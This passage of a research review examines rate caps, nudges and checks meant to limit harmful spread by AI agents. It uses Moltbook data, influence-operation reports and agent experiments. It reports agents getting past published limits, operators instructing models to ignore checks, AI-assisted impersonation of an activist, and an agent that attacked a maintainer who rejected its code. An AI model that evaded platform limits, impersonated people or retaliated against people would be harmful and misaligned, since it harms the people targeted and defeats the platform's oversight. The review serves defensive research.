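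Some flooding may be aimed at language models rather than human readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think its main target is the software that collects text to train these models. If so, the articles can influence the models without anyone sharing them, and a limit on sharing would make no difference.

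**Coordinated endorsement** can be just as hard to limit. A thousand accounts can give a post a thousand likes if each acts once, and no practical rate cap would stop that. Inflating view counts takes more activity from each account. Anthropic saw a request on the Malaysian platform for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister, which would take 1,000 views from each of a thousand accounts. A daily cap on the views counted from one account would greatly slow this.

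A circuit breaker on the promoted post would help in both cases, because a sudden burst of support would trigger it. One that counts the messages a target receives would also help against coordinated harassment. Both circuit breakers would sometimes interrupt genuine public enthusiasm or anger, which can also arrive in bursts.

**Slow infiltration** requires credibility more than volume, and an operator can borrow credibility from other people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found dozens of articles with misattributed authors on the institute's website, and some of its listed experts had died before it existed. The site had published nothing before October 2025, so dozens of articles by the following August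 would be a few a week at most, a pace that a rate cap would not have affected.

Some operations combine methods that need different limits. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian campaign that planted articles under false bylines and posted comments in bulk. A rate cap could reduce the comments if a few accounts posted most of them, but the articles would still appear.

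**One-to-one persuasion** can work without any amplification. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory research in which conversations with language models changed deeply held beliefs. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, operators linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, imitate him, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

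WhatsApp's cap on messages to people who don't reply would have done little here, because the contacts were replying. A cap on how many chats can receive a message at once would have slowed the impersonation accounts at one point, when they sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. With a limit of five chats, they would have needed at least seven rounds. A rate cap could also limit how many people one agent persuades, since software can hold thousands of conversations at a time, but it wouldn't protect someone already in one of those conversations.

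**A single damaging act** is possible under any rate cap that lets an agent act at all. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly published a single post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, but one such accusation could have put someone in danger even if only one official had read it.

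Formal settings can give a single statement unusual weight. Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials in the United Arab Emirates. The campaign used Claude to write two speeches, which two people were to give as testimony at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in one passage that the testimony was delivered, but in another that it could not confirm the testimony reached its intended audience.

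One-to-one persuasion and single acts count as harmful amplification only if other people or agents pass the content on, as might happen with an attack on a named person. The relevant limits are then the ones on everyone who shares it, because limits on the agent that wrote it would come too late.

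## What happened when agents themselves were limited?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and changed its rules at least six times in its first five weeks. It is the first live platform where researchers have compared what agents did before and after a limit. Activity fell sharply after several of the changes, but it had already been fluctuating widely, and the limits explain less of the fall than the headline figures suggest. The simplest limit, a daily cap on comments, failed within a week.

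### How agents take part

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while people look on. To sign up an agent, an operator gives it one line of text. In the version that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in January, that line is an instruction to read a file on Moltbook's website and follow the instructions in it. The agent registers itself and sends the operator a link, and the operator then posts on X to prove ownership.

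Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its operator's computer. OpenClaw wakes the agent at regular intervals, in a cycle called the heartbeat, to go through a checklist of recurring tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Moltbook's file has the agent add a task to that list. At each visit, the agent must fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow its steps, such as checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. A third file, which Moltbook added in its first weeks, sets out limits.

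An agent's behavior also depends on its operator's files, which set its personality and rules for posting. *When Agents Talk* compares the result to a programmable persona. Some operators give their agents much more freedom than others.

Moltbook can rewrite the text its agents act on and have most of them read the new version within hours, which no human social network can do. But this makes it easy to confuse a published limit with an enforced one. A published limit is a number in a file, and it works only if an agent reads the file and the language model complies. It doesn't affect a script that sends comments straight to Moltbook's server, because the script never has to open the file. Only an enforced limit is a rate cap, because the server itself refuses or hides anything over the limit.

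### Six changes in five weeks

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. They also compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files, each with the one before, and identified six changes. They then compared activity in the week before each change with activity in the week after, or in the four days after the last change.

| Date (2026) | Change | Before and after |
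|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that received any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | First-day caps for new agents: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | Actions per new agent: 32.91 to 3.96 (down 88%) |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 (down 83%) |
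| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 (up 160%); spam rate: 8.3% to 15.6% (up 87%) |
| About 1 March | New checklist, including a line against needless posting | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 (down 48%) |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints, such as rate limits and content filters, change agents' behaviour immediately, but that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in their checklist.

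These are natural experiments without a comparison group, since Moltbook changed the text for everyone at once. Activity was also very unstable that month. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a day between 4 and 6 February. On 11 and 12 February, agents created up to 149,000 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. Almost any two neighbouring weeks in February would differ greatly, with or without a new rule.

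**The comment limit** had the worst timing, because it appeared on the day a security breach came to light and the site was offline until 3 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents then hid the limit's effect. But the limit may have had no effect, as the events of 5 February suggest.

**More frequent check-ins**, the opposite of a rate cap, gave an agent that had visited every four hours eight times as many chances to act. The number of posts grew much faster than agents could comment on them, and the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds. A longer interval between visits might therefore be an easy way to reduce posting, but the comparison is poor because the week before the change included the shutdown.

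### The caps on new agents

New agents posted almost as much after the first-day caps as before, averaging 3.57 first-day posts instead of 3.78. Their average number of actions fell much more, from 33 to 4, which makes the caps look like the best evidence for limits. The average of 3.57 posts is also above the stated cap of 3, which would be impossible if the server had refused every post after the third. The researchers may have counted an agent's first day differently from the platform, for example from its first post instead of its registration. Otherwise some agents exceeded the cap.

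Almost all of the reduction was in actions other than posts, mainly comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments could have that effect only if a few agents had been doing nearly all the commenting. Suppose one new agent in 50 left 1,450 comments on its first day and the rest left none. The average would be 29, and an enforced cap of 20 would lower it to 0.4 while affecting only that one agent. This would be an excellent result for a cap, and it is plausible on a site with so much automated commenting.

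However, commenting collapsed across all of Moltbook in the same week, so older agents, which the caps did not cover, must also have been commenting much less. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare new agents with earlier new agents, but not with older agents at the same time, so their figures can't show how much of the 88% was due to the caps.

The caps also applied per account, and the number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629 between the two periods. Their total first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to about 245,000, even though the average agent posted slightly less.

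### The cryptocurrency rule

The rule of 14 February was a sentence in the instruction file telling agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, although Zerhoudi and colleagues call it a content filter. The number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

By those figures, total posting in the main community fell by about 80%, from roughly 59,000 posts a day to 12,000. Posts on other subjects, which the rule didn't mention, fell by 79%. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 5,100 a day, but there were 4,167. On this estimate, the rule reduced them by about 18%. Most of the apparent effect came from the end of the surge of 11 and 12 February, which was in the week before the rule.

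The rule may have worked better after its first week. Cryptocurrency posts made up 15.1% of the main community's posts in the week before 25 February. The share rose to 53.1% the next week, although nothing suggests Moltbook had withdrawn the rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues think agents promoting cryptocurrency may have got around the new verification puzzles or exploited the looser rules on following.

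### The verification puzzles

The puzzles added friction by requiring an agent, from 25 February, to solve an obfuscated maths problem before its post became publicly visible. This test is easy for a language model and presumably hard for a simple script that doesn't use one, whereas a CAPTCHA is meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

Daily posts rose by 160% in the next week, and the proportion marked as spam nearly doubled. Posts that passed verification rose only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, and their share of all posts fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. Posts still pending rose from about 3,500 to 21,100 a day, and their share rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the system worked structurally but failed functionally. That seems too harsh, because their totals include pending posts, which other agents may never have seen.

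If the pending posts stayed hidden, the puzzles kept most of the surge out of view. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which followed agents on Moltbook for a week, suggests they did stay hidden. It reports that posts and comments remained invisible when an agent failed a puzzle or let it expire. A fair test of the puzzles would compare the spam rate among visible posts before and after the change. The surge may have been unrelated to the puzzles, since Moltbook relaxed its rules on following at the same time.

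### A line of text and a 48% fall

The last change replaced an eight-step checklist with a four-step one that included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts then fell by 48%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to that line. They class it as a structural constraint, a "volume suppressor", although agents could still post. If the line did cause the fall, it is evidence that soft guidance can work.

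It is uncertain whether the new checklist caused the fall in posts. Posting had surged after 25 February, and the surge may simply have been ending. The new level of 17,616 posts a day was still 45% above the level before the surge. The date of the change is also approximate, because the first archived copy of the new checklist is from 5 March, and only four days of data follow it.

Other instructions in the same checklist had little effect. Agents now had to treat replies to their own posts as their first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. They also had an explicit instruction to upvote everything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. These small changes don't show that putting guidance in the checklist makes it effective, though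 four days may have been too short for a difference to appear.

The distinction between hard constraints and soft guidance therefore doesn't fit the six results very well. The most precise numerical limit had no visible effect, and the largest fall in total posting followed a piece of advice. It makes more sense to sort the rules by whether the server enforced them. The server clearly did something with the puzzles, because it marked posts as pending. The cryptocurrency rule and the line about needless posting were only text. The server may or may not have enforced the first-day caps, and the average of 3.57 posts suggests that enforcement was incomplete at best.

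### The flood of 5 February

Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts left 118,199 comments between them on 5 February, five days after Moltbook published its comment limit. The limit of 100 comments per account should have held them to 400.

These accounts also ignored the 20-second pause. The pause alone would have allowed each account 4,320 comments a day, but the busiest left about 46,000 in total, almost all of them on that day. The typical gap between comments was a tenth of a second or less. The server was therefore not enforcing either part of the limit on these accounts. A third-party copy of the file on the website Implexa gives the daily limit as 50, so the published number may have varied, but the accounts far exceeded either figure.

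Other accounts also exceeded the limit. One left 8,337 comments in about ten hours on the same day. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the number of active agents in early February at roughly 15,000. If about that many were active on the day of 2.2 million comments, the average agent left nearly 150. *Moltbook Risk Assessment*, an earlier report on the site's first days, described "massive spam activity with no apparent rate limiting", and publishing a limit does not seem to have changed that.

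The four accounts, which Li believes had a single operator, mostly commented on new posts with few votes. Their comments appeared an average of about 12 minutes after the post, compared with 2.4 hours for other comments, and arriving early may have made them more prominent. Their comments were also more varied than those of ordinary agents, so a filter for repeated text might have missed them, but an enforced limit on the number of comments would have caught them easily.

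In his abstract, Li writes that the accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5% "after platform intervention". In the results section he mentions no intervention, only that the accounts "effectively ceased activity" after 5 February. The fall could have happened because Moltbook banned the accounts or began to enforce its limit, or because the operator finished, ran out of money or moved to new accounts.

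The 0.5% figure is doubtful. Li collected all comments up to 5 February, but after that only those on selected posts, most of which had at least 20 comments. The accounts most often targeted new posts with few votes, which were less likely to be selected unless the accounts had already flooded them with comments. Also, 39% of all the comments he collected had no author's name, so some of them could have come from the same accounts.

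New high-volume accounts also appeared. One left 6,705 comments, usually three seconds apart, and Li reads the regular spacing as a sign of a rate-limited script. The limit may have been Moltbook's, in which case it was much looser than the published one, or the script's author may have chosen the interval. The flood shows that a published limit can fail completely, but its end is not evidence that an enforced limit worked.

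### Deleting spam afterwards

A few days later Moltbook faced a flood of posts, and this time there is good evidence that it acted. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, collected posts on 9 February and again on 16 February, and found that 57,093 posts from the first collection were missing from the second. About 87% of the missing posts matched keywords for spam, mostly automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens.

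The deletions were highly selective. Of the 57,113 posts created on 9 February, 89% disappeared, compared with 1.1% of the posts from before 7 February. In the period from 7 to 9 February, the visible spam rate fell from 62.6% to 1.0%. None of the caps on human sharing separated harmful from harmless posts nearly as well, but this spam was unusually easy to recognise because it contained a standard command for creating a token, which a false news story doesn't.

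The caps on new agents began on 8 February but did not prevent the worst day in these data, 9 February. Accounts more than a day old were exempt, and someone with enough new accounts could have stayed within the caps anyway. Agents could read the spam until it was deleted.

Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded up to 149,000 posts a day in the week after 10 February, but Chen and colleagues describe the same week as stable, with about 4,000 posts a day and little spam. The most likely explanation is that Moltbook deleted or hid most of the surge before 16 February. Chen and colleagues could not have noticed, because they made their first collection before the surge started. If this explanation is right, Moltbook deleted far more than 57,093 posts, and the week appeared calm because it was constantly removing them.

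Removing the spam did not bring discussion back. The average post received 31.7 comments up to 6 February, 8.3 during the spam crisis and 1.7 in the following week. Chen and colleagues think novelty was wearing off, though they also mention platform throttling as a possible cause. Either way, discussion declined steeply throughout February, so any limit introduced that month would have been followed by less activity.

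Floods of comments remained a problem over the longer term. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. They found that spam bots had flooded 33,578 posts, or 0.8% of the total. These posts held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all comments and an average of about 300 per post. A small number of accounts had written most of them, often repeating the same text. A cap on how many comments one account can leave on one post would have greatly reduced the flooding and left more than 99% of posts unaffected.

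### What an enforced limit might have removed

Spam comments may not be the most harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues also classified about 2.5 million posts and comments by how harmful they were, using software that extended the judgements of two human experts. They rated 688,418 (27.6%) as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten accounts wrote 141,258 of these, or about a fifth.

Given this concentration, we can roughly estimate the effect of enforcing the original limit. At 100 comments a day, each account could have left at most 4,000 comments in 40 days. If nearly everything these ten accounts wrote was a comment, and the harmful proportion of each account's output stayed the same, they would have produced at most 25,600 harmful items. That is about 116,000 fewer than they did produce, a reduction equal to 17% of all the harmful content in the data.

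About half of the content the limit would have removed from these accounts was harmful, so the limit would have been much more selective than a retweet limit on Twitter's supersharers. Nearly two-thirds of what six of the ten accounts wrote was harmful, as was more than 90% of what two others wrote.

The estimate assumes that the operators would not have opened more accounts, though that would be their obvious response. It also relies on a broad definition of harm. "Manipulative" covers rhetoric such as flattery and appeals to fear, and other agents may not have acted on any of it.

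### After Meta bought the site

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The study of the six changes ends one day before the agreement. No later study appears to have compared agents' behaviour before and after a new limit, but there are signs that Moltbook was enforcing some limits by the spring.

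The clearest sign comes from *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, published in May. When its agents reached Moltbook's rate limits, they kept waking up on schedule but produced no visible output, and the researchers sometimes had to intervene by hand. According to a session log on the website ChatBotKit, Moltbook also blocked an agent's post and all of its votes until the agent's operator had verified an email address and connected an X account.

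Even an enforced limit can be too high to reduce how much an account posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which uses data up to 29 March, reports a limit of about 100 requests a minute on the interface that agents use. The busiest account in the February flood averaged about 32 comments a minute over the day, so it could have posted the same number under that limit by spacing them evenly.

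By October, agents were creating about 10,000 posts a day, and the number active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of 124,000. De Marzo and colleagues describe a slow decline after the launch. The number of new agents had also dropped to a few tens a day, so the decline should not be credited to enforcement.

### From Moltbook to platforms with people

Moltbook is a much better guide to how agents post than to how harmful content spreads. The studies of its rules count posts and comments, not how often others passed a message on. In about 86% of the threads with comments, every comment replied directly to the original post. Nobody tested a breadth or depth cap, and the results don't give any reproduction number (R). Since people were mostly spectators, the results also don't show whether limits on agents would change what people see or believe.

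It is unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting by themselves. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* points out that Moltbook does not verify whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. Irregular timing alone evidently can't show whether a person is involved, because researchers interpret it differently. Li treats regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human involvement, and by this test only 15.3% of the agents with enough posts looked autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, but took it as a sign of automation because the agents acted in bursts too fast for any person.

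The effects of Moltbook's written rules are the least likely to carry over to other platforms. Its agents had instructions to fetch the platform's file and follow it. An agent running a fake account on X or Facebook has instructions from its operator, who has no reason to include the platform's rules. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, because the server can refuse a request from any sender.

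Moltbook's operators also had little reason to persist. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% were inactive for at least the last two days of the 40-day study. Someone who set up an agent out of curiosity may give up when posting becomes inconvenient, but a paid campaigner or a scammer is more likely to look for a workaround.

The agents' speed is more likely to matter elsewhere. Of the Moltbook posts that received comments, 52% got their first within a minute and 81% within five minutes. De Marzo and colleagues found that ten-hour-old posts attracted new comments at about a tenth of the rate of one-hour-old posts, a pattern similar to Twitter's. A moderator who takes twelve hours to respond would miss most of the activity. An enforced pause of 20 seconds between comments would hardly bother a person, but the fastest accounts could have left 200 comments in that time.

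## Do AI agents respond to nudges and delays as people do?

AI agents mostly do not respond to nudges and delays as people do. A delay alone does not change an agent's decision, because the language model processes nothing while the agent waits. The wording of a notice can change what a model does, sometimes more than it changes what people do, but often it just makes the model less likely to act at all. Asking the model to judge the content before it acts has worked better, though models often go ahead even after rating the content untrustworthy.

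### What happens during a pause

When an app makes someone wait ten seconds before sharing a post, the person loses that time but may use it to reconsider. An AI agent's program calls the language model only when it needs a decision, so once the model has decided to share, the program can wait ten seconds or ten hours and then send the post without calling the model again. The program can do other work while it waits.

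Extra steps burden an agent just as little. If dismissing a confirmation screen takes a person two seconds, doing it for 500 posts would take about 17 minutes, which would put most people off. A script could dismiss all 500 screens with nobody present.

A pause leads to reflection only if the program shows the model the post again, preferably with a reason to reconsider. The operator controls this, and can instruct the model to ignore requests to reconsider or write the program to confirm automatically so that the model never sees them. Sharing prompts are therefore more likely to work on agents with careless operators than on agents with malicious ones.

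### Defaults and suggestions

A nudge changes how a choice looks while leaving every option open. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight language models with people in a game about choosing a basket of prizes. The baskets' contents are hidden, and players can spend points to uncover them one cell at a time. A good player uncovers enough to choose well without spending too many points.

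In one version, the game offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. With the offer, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded about as much as people did. When the game instead suggested a basket at the start, 37% of people took the suggestion, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time.

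A suggestion made after the player had chosen is more like a sharing prompt, because it invites the player to reconsider. About 34% of people switched. Most models switched more often, sometimes to a worse basket, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched 13% to 15% of the time. The paper's title also overstates the results for a third nudge, which made one row of cells cheaper to uncover. Three models started with that row more often than people did, but most started with it less often.

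Asking the models to reason step by step changed some of their choices, but they remained sensitive to nudges. Charging them points to uncover cells did not reliably restrain them either. Without a nudge, GPT-4o Mini spent so many points uncovering cells that it earned about 143, fewer than the 150 it could have expected from choosing at random.

These results suggest that making "do not share" the default could greatly reduce sharing by some agents. Any improvement in what they share would depend on how well the platform chooses the default. GPT-4o Mini's earnings rose to about 180 points when it followed the default, because that basket was usually a good one. A platform that can't tell which posts are false would have to use the same default for all of them, which would only cut volume. A manipulator could exploit the same sensitivity by presenting sharing as the recommended option. All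 eight models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A question before the action

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to testing a check before sharing. They wrote 196 false notices that asked for passwords or payments, or announced changes to schedules and procedures. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. A simulated user then asked a model to act on the notice, using simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars.

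In the basic version, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In a second version, the researchers left out the rating, and in a third they kept it but added a general warning beforehand. The table shows how often each model carried out the requested action.

| Model | False notices, no rating | False notices, rating first | False notices, warning and rating | Genuine notices, rating first | Genuine notices, warning and rating |
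|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Leaving out the rating raised harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. The increase was 27 points for notices that asked for passwords or payments and 7 points for the others.

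The question also seems to have reduced only harmful actions. Kanaan and colleagues tested two of the models on 204 real text-message scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests. Asking for a rating first reduced harmful actions from 92% to 78% for Llama and from 94% to 87% for Gemma-2-9B. Both models carried out 97.5% of the genuine requests with or without the question. This is the best sign so far that a check could improve what agents do without reducing legitimate activity, but it rests on a single run of two small models.

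The warning was less selective. It cut Gemini's harmful actions by about three-quarters, but also cut its legitimate ones by nearly half. If false and genuine notices were equally common, the harmful share of Gemini's actions would fall from 25% to 13%. Llama's would fall only from 44% to 40%, so the warning would mainly make Llama act less often.

The models often acted on false notices even when they had judged them correctly, carrying out between 27% and 99% of those they had rated 3 or lower. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 5 percentage points.

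The user's request mattered much more. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by 46%, and legitimate ones fell by a similar proportion. This is a problem for any check on an agent that has been told to post something, because the agent may express doubt and then post it anyway. A platform could block posts that the model itself rates as doubtful, but an operator could get around this by telling the model to give everything a 7.

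Training the models had a larger effect than warning them. The researchers used examples to train Llama and Gemma-2-9B to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones. With the rating question, harmful actions on the real attacks fell to 27% for Llama and 16% for Gemma, although Gemma carried out only 84% of genuine requests. Without the question, the rates were still 71% and 44%. However, a platform cannot retrain a model it does not own.

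None of these tests involved sharing. A model may be more careful with a payment than with a post, because the possible loss is more obvious.

### When a second look adds bad evidence

A second look at the content can also backfire if the evidence has got worse since the first. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, put six agents in a small network and instructed one, the fabricator, to promote a false claim. The other five had no instruction to favour it. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could then find.

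The researchers tested ten models on 540 invented claims. When asked directly, no model accepted more than 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds in the network, the acceptance rate among the five ordinary agents ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. The newest models did better than most, but their rates, averaged over the three network layouts, were still 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

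In one trial with GPT-5.5, the claim was that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. One agent answered "uncertain" because the only support it found was the fabricator's own article. By the next round, two other agents had accepted the claim and published articles about the wristband, so waiting had only given the false evidence time to accumulate. All three of the first agent's search results now repeated the claim, and it accepted the claim and wrote its own article.

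The team also compared four countermeasures, using only Qwen3-8B, a small model. The researchers stopped the fabricator after the first few rounds in every case, including the one without a countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | When it applied | Agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently | Throughout | 79.7% |
| "Official source" labels on genuine pages | Throughout | 83.4% |
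| Article refuting the claim | From round 6 | 57.1% |
| Platform notice that the claim is false | From round 6 | 27.8% |

The reminder is the closest of these to a sharing prompt. It was a one-sentence instruction to form their own judgement and assess information from other sources before relying on it. Agents saw it every round, but it reduced acceptance by only about 6%. Another wording or a stronger model might give a different result.

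Yu and colleagues conclude that targeted corrections work better than general precautions. The early measures were general, while the later ones named the claim and disputed it, so the later ones may have worked better because of their content rather than their timing. A specific notice before the claim spread might have worked even better, but the team did not test one. Both corrections also require someone to find out that the claim is false.

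All 540 claims were false, so the experiment can't show whether any of the measures improved the agents' judgement. A notice that made agents reject everything, true or false, would have got a perfect score.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that limits on volume would help. Qwen3-8B accepted the claim 88% of the time when one of ten search results was a fabricated article, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. A rate cap that cut the number of fabricated articles from five to one would have made little difference to an agent that had already found one. Stopping the fabricator also had almost no effect on acceptance, because its articles stayed online and the other agents kept their notes.

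### How many others have shared

Agents may also decide what to share based on what other accounts have done. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this with one small model, Mistral 7B. They told it to act as a social media user "that tries to maximize engagement", showed it one of four short political posts, and told it how many of the accounts it followed had supported the post. They then asked whether it would reshare the post, repeating each question 200 times.

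Whether an agent shared a post depended on both how many of the accounts it followed had shared it and how many accounts it followed in total. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent following 20 accounts needed to see about six sharers before it was more likely than not to share the post, whereas one following 152 accounts needed between 12 and 18.

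Baumann and Starnini then placed agents in networks of 1,000 and gave them another chance to share whenever more of their contacts did so. Let f(i) be the probability that an agent shares when it sees i sharers. If it has seen the number of sharers rise from 1 to m, the probability that it has shared by then is

F = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

Like the reproduction number, this formula has no time term, and these agents don't remember earlier decisions or lose interest. Slowing them all equally would therefore only delay the spread.

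The formula also shows how repeated exposure can weaken a check. If an agent has a 20% chance of sharing a post each time it sees it, and five of its contacts share the post one after another, the agent will end up sharing it 67% of the time. A check that halved the chance at each decision, to 10%, would reduce this only to 41%. Making the agent's first refusal final would reduce it to 20%, even if the chance of sharing at that first decision stayed the same.

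The researchers point out that a platform could also change how agents respond by showing the number of sharers differently or hiding it. Their agents rarely shared when only a small fraction of their contacts had, so hiding the number might reduce sharing. But a model given no information about other accounts may not behave like one shown that few of them have shared.

Such a change would affect volume, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would improve quality. The posts were opinions, such as "Migration must be stopped", and the agents had no information about accuracy. The results also depend on a single instruction, and the same model might respond very differently if an operator asked for caution instead of engagement.

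### Negative posts and neutral replies

Pauses may help people partly because anger fades, but an agent can write a calm reply without having to calm down first. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) used software to label the sentiment of nearly 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook. Posts with negative sentiment drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. Of the replies to negative posts and comments, 53% were neutral, 30% were negative and 17% were positive. The researchers conclude that agents mostly neutralise negativity.

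That conclusion is too strong, because most replies on Moltbook were neutral anyway, including 56% of replies to neutral messages. Some negativity did carry over, since 30% of replies to negative messages were negative, compared with 20% when the researchers shuffled the replies at random. Negative posts also drew more comments, so they attracted roughly six times as many negative replies as neutral posts did.

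A check that asked agents to calm down would therefore be unnecessary for most replies. It would also do little about misinformation, since a neutral reply can repeat a false claim. Ben chaabane and colleagues acknowledge that neutral replies may be evasive or bland rather than constructive. They did not study resharing, and their archive is incomplete. It runs to 6 May but contains far fewer comments than Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by early March.

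### Agents as stand-ins for people

The experiments above test AI agents themselves, whose behaviour a platform would want to limit. The main uncertainty is whether the agents would behave the same way on a real platform with a real operator's instructions. Other researchers use language models as stand-ins for human users to try to predict how people would respond. Those results are useful only if the models respond as people do, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

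In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used three surveys in which a total of 1,571 people said whether they believed certain false claims and would share them. The researchers gave language models a profile of each person and asked them to answer as that person would. In the health survey, the correlation between belief and willingness to share was 0.61 for the real respondents and about 0.93 for the simulated ones. In the climate survey, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.96.

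The simulated people were also much more predictable than real people. In the health survey, the profiles explained 19% of the variation in real people's willingness to share, but 86% of the variation among the simulated people. The models relied heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and gave almost no weight to whom people talked to, even though that helped explain the real answers.

These errors would distort a simulated test of the measures discussed here. Accuracy reminders are meant for people who share things they don't really believe. Simulated people rarely do this, so a reminder would have little to correct and might look useless. A fact-check that changed their beliefs would look too effective, because their sharing would change too. A test of reach caps would also be unreliable, because those caps work by changing who hears from whom, and personal networks had little effect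 on the models' responses.

Giving the models much more information about each person does not solve the problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was only about 0.20. In a study of news sharing, the twins' answers favoured articles from trustworthy sources, but the people's answers did not. A test on these twins would probably exaggerate the benefit of labelling sources.

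Models overreact to some interventions and underreact to others, so researchers can't correct for the errors by assuming that models always overreact. In another of the studies by Peng and colleagues, considering the other side of an issue changed the twins' views less than it changed people's, but in the basket game, most models followed suggestions more readily than people did. Researchers still have to test a sharing prompt or a cap on people to find out how people respond to it.

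## Can a limit hold when one operator runs many agents?

A limit on each account does little to restrain an operator who can cheaply open more accounts. Forwarding limits slowed people down partly because most people have one phone number and limited patience, and neither holds back someone running automated agents. To restrain that operator, the limit would have to cover all their accounts together, or extra accounts would have to be expensive. Both approaches usually require checking who is behind an account.

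### The Sybil problem

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed the problem for networks of computers that share work without knowing each other. Such a network can guard against a dishonest machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this fails if one person controls them all. A cap per account has the same weakness when one operator runs many accounts.

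Without a central authority, a network can test whether two accounts belong to different parties by giving each a task that takes a lot of computing power. But Douceur proved that someone with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest member can then pass as 50 members. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, one computer can do the tasks one after another and open an unlimited number of accounts. Moltbook's verification puzzles had this flaw, because one language model could solve them for any number of accounts in turn.

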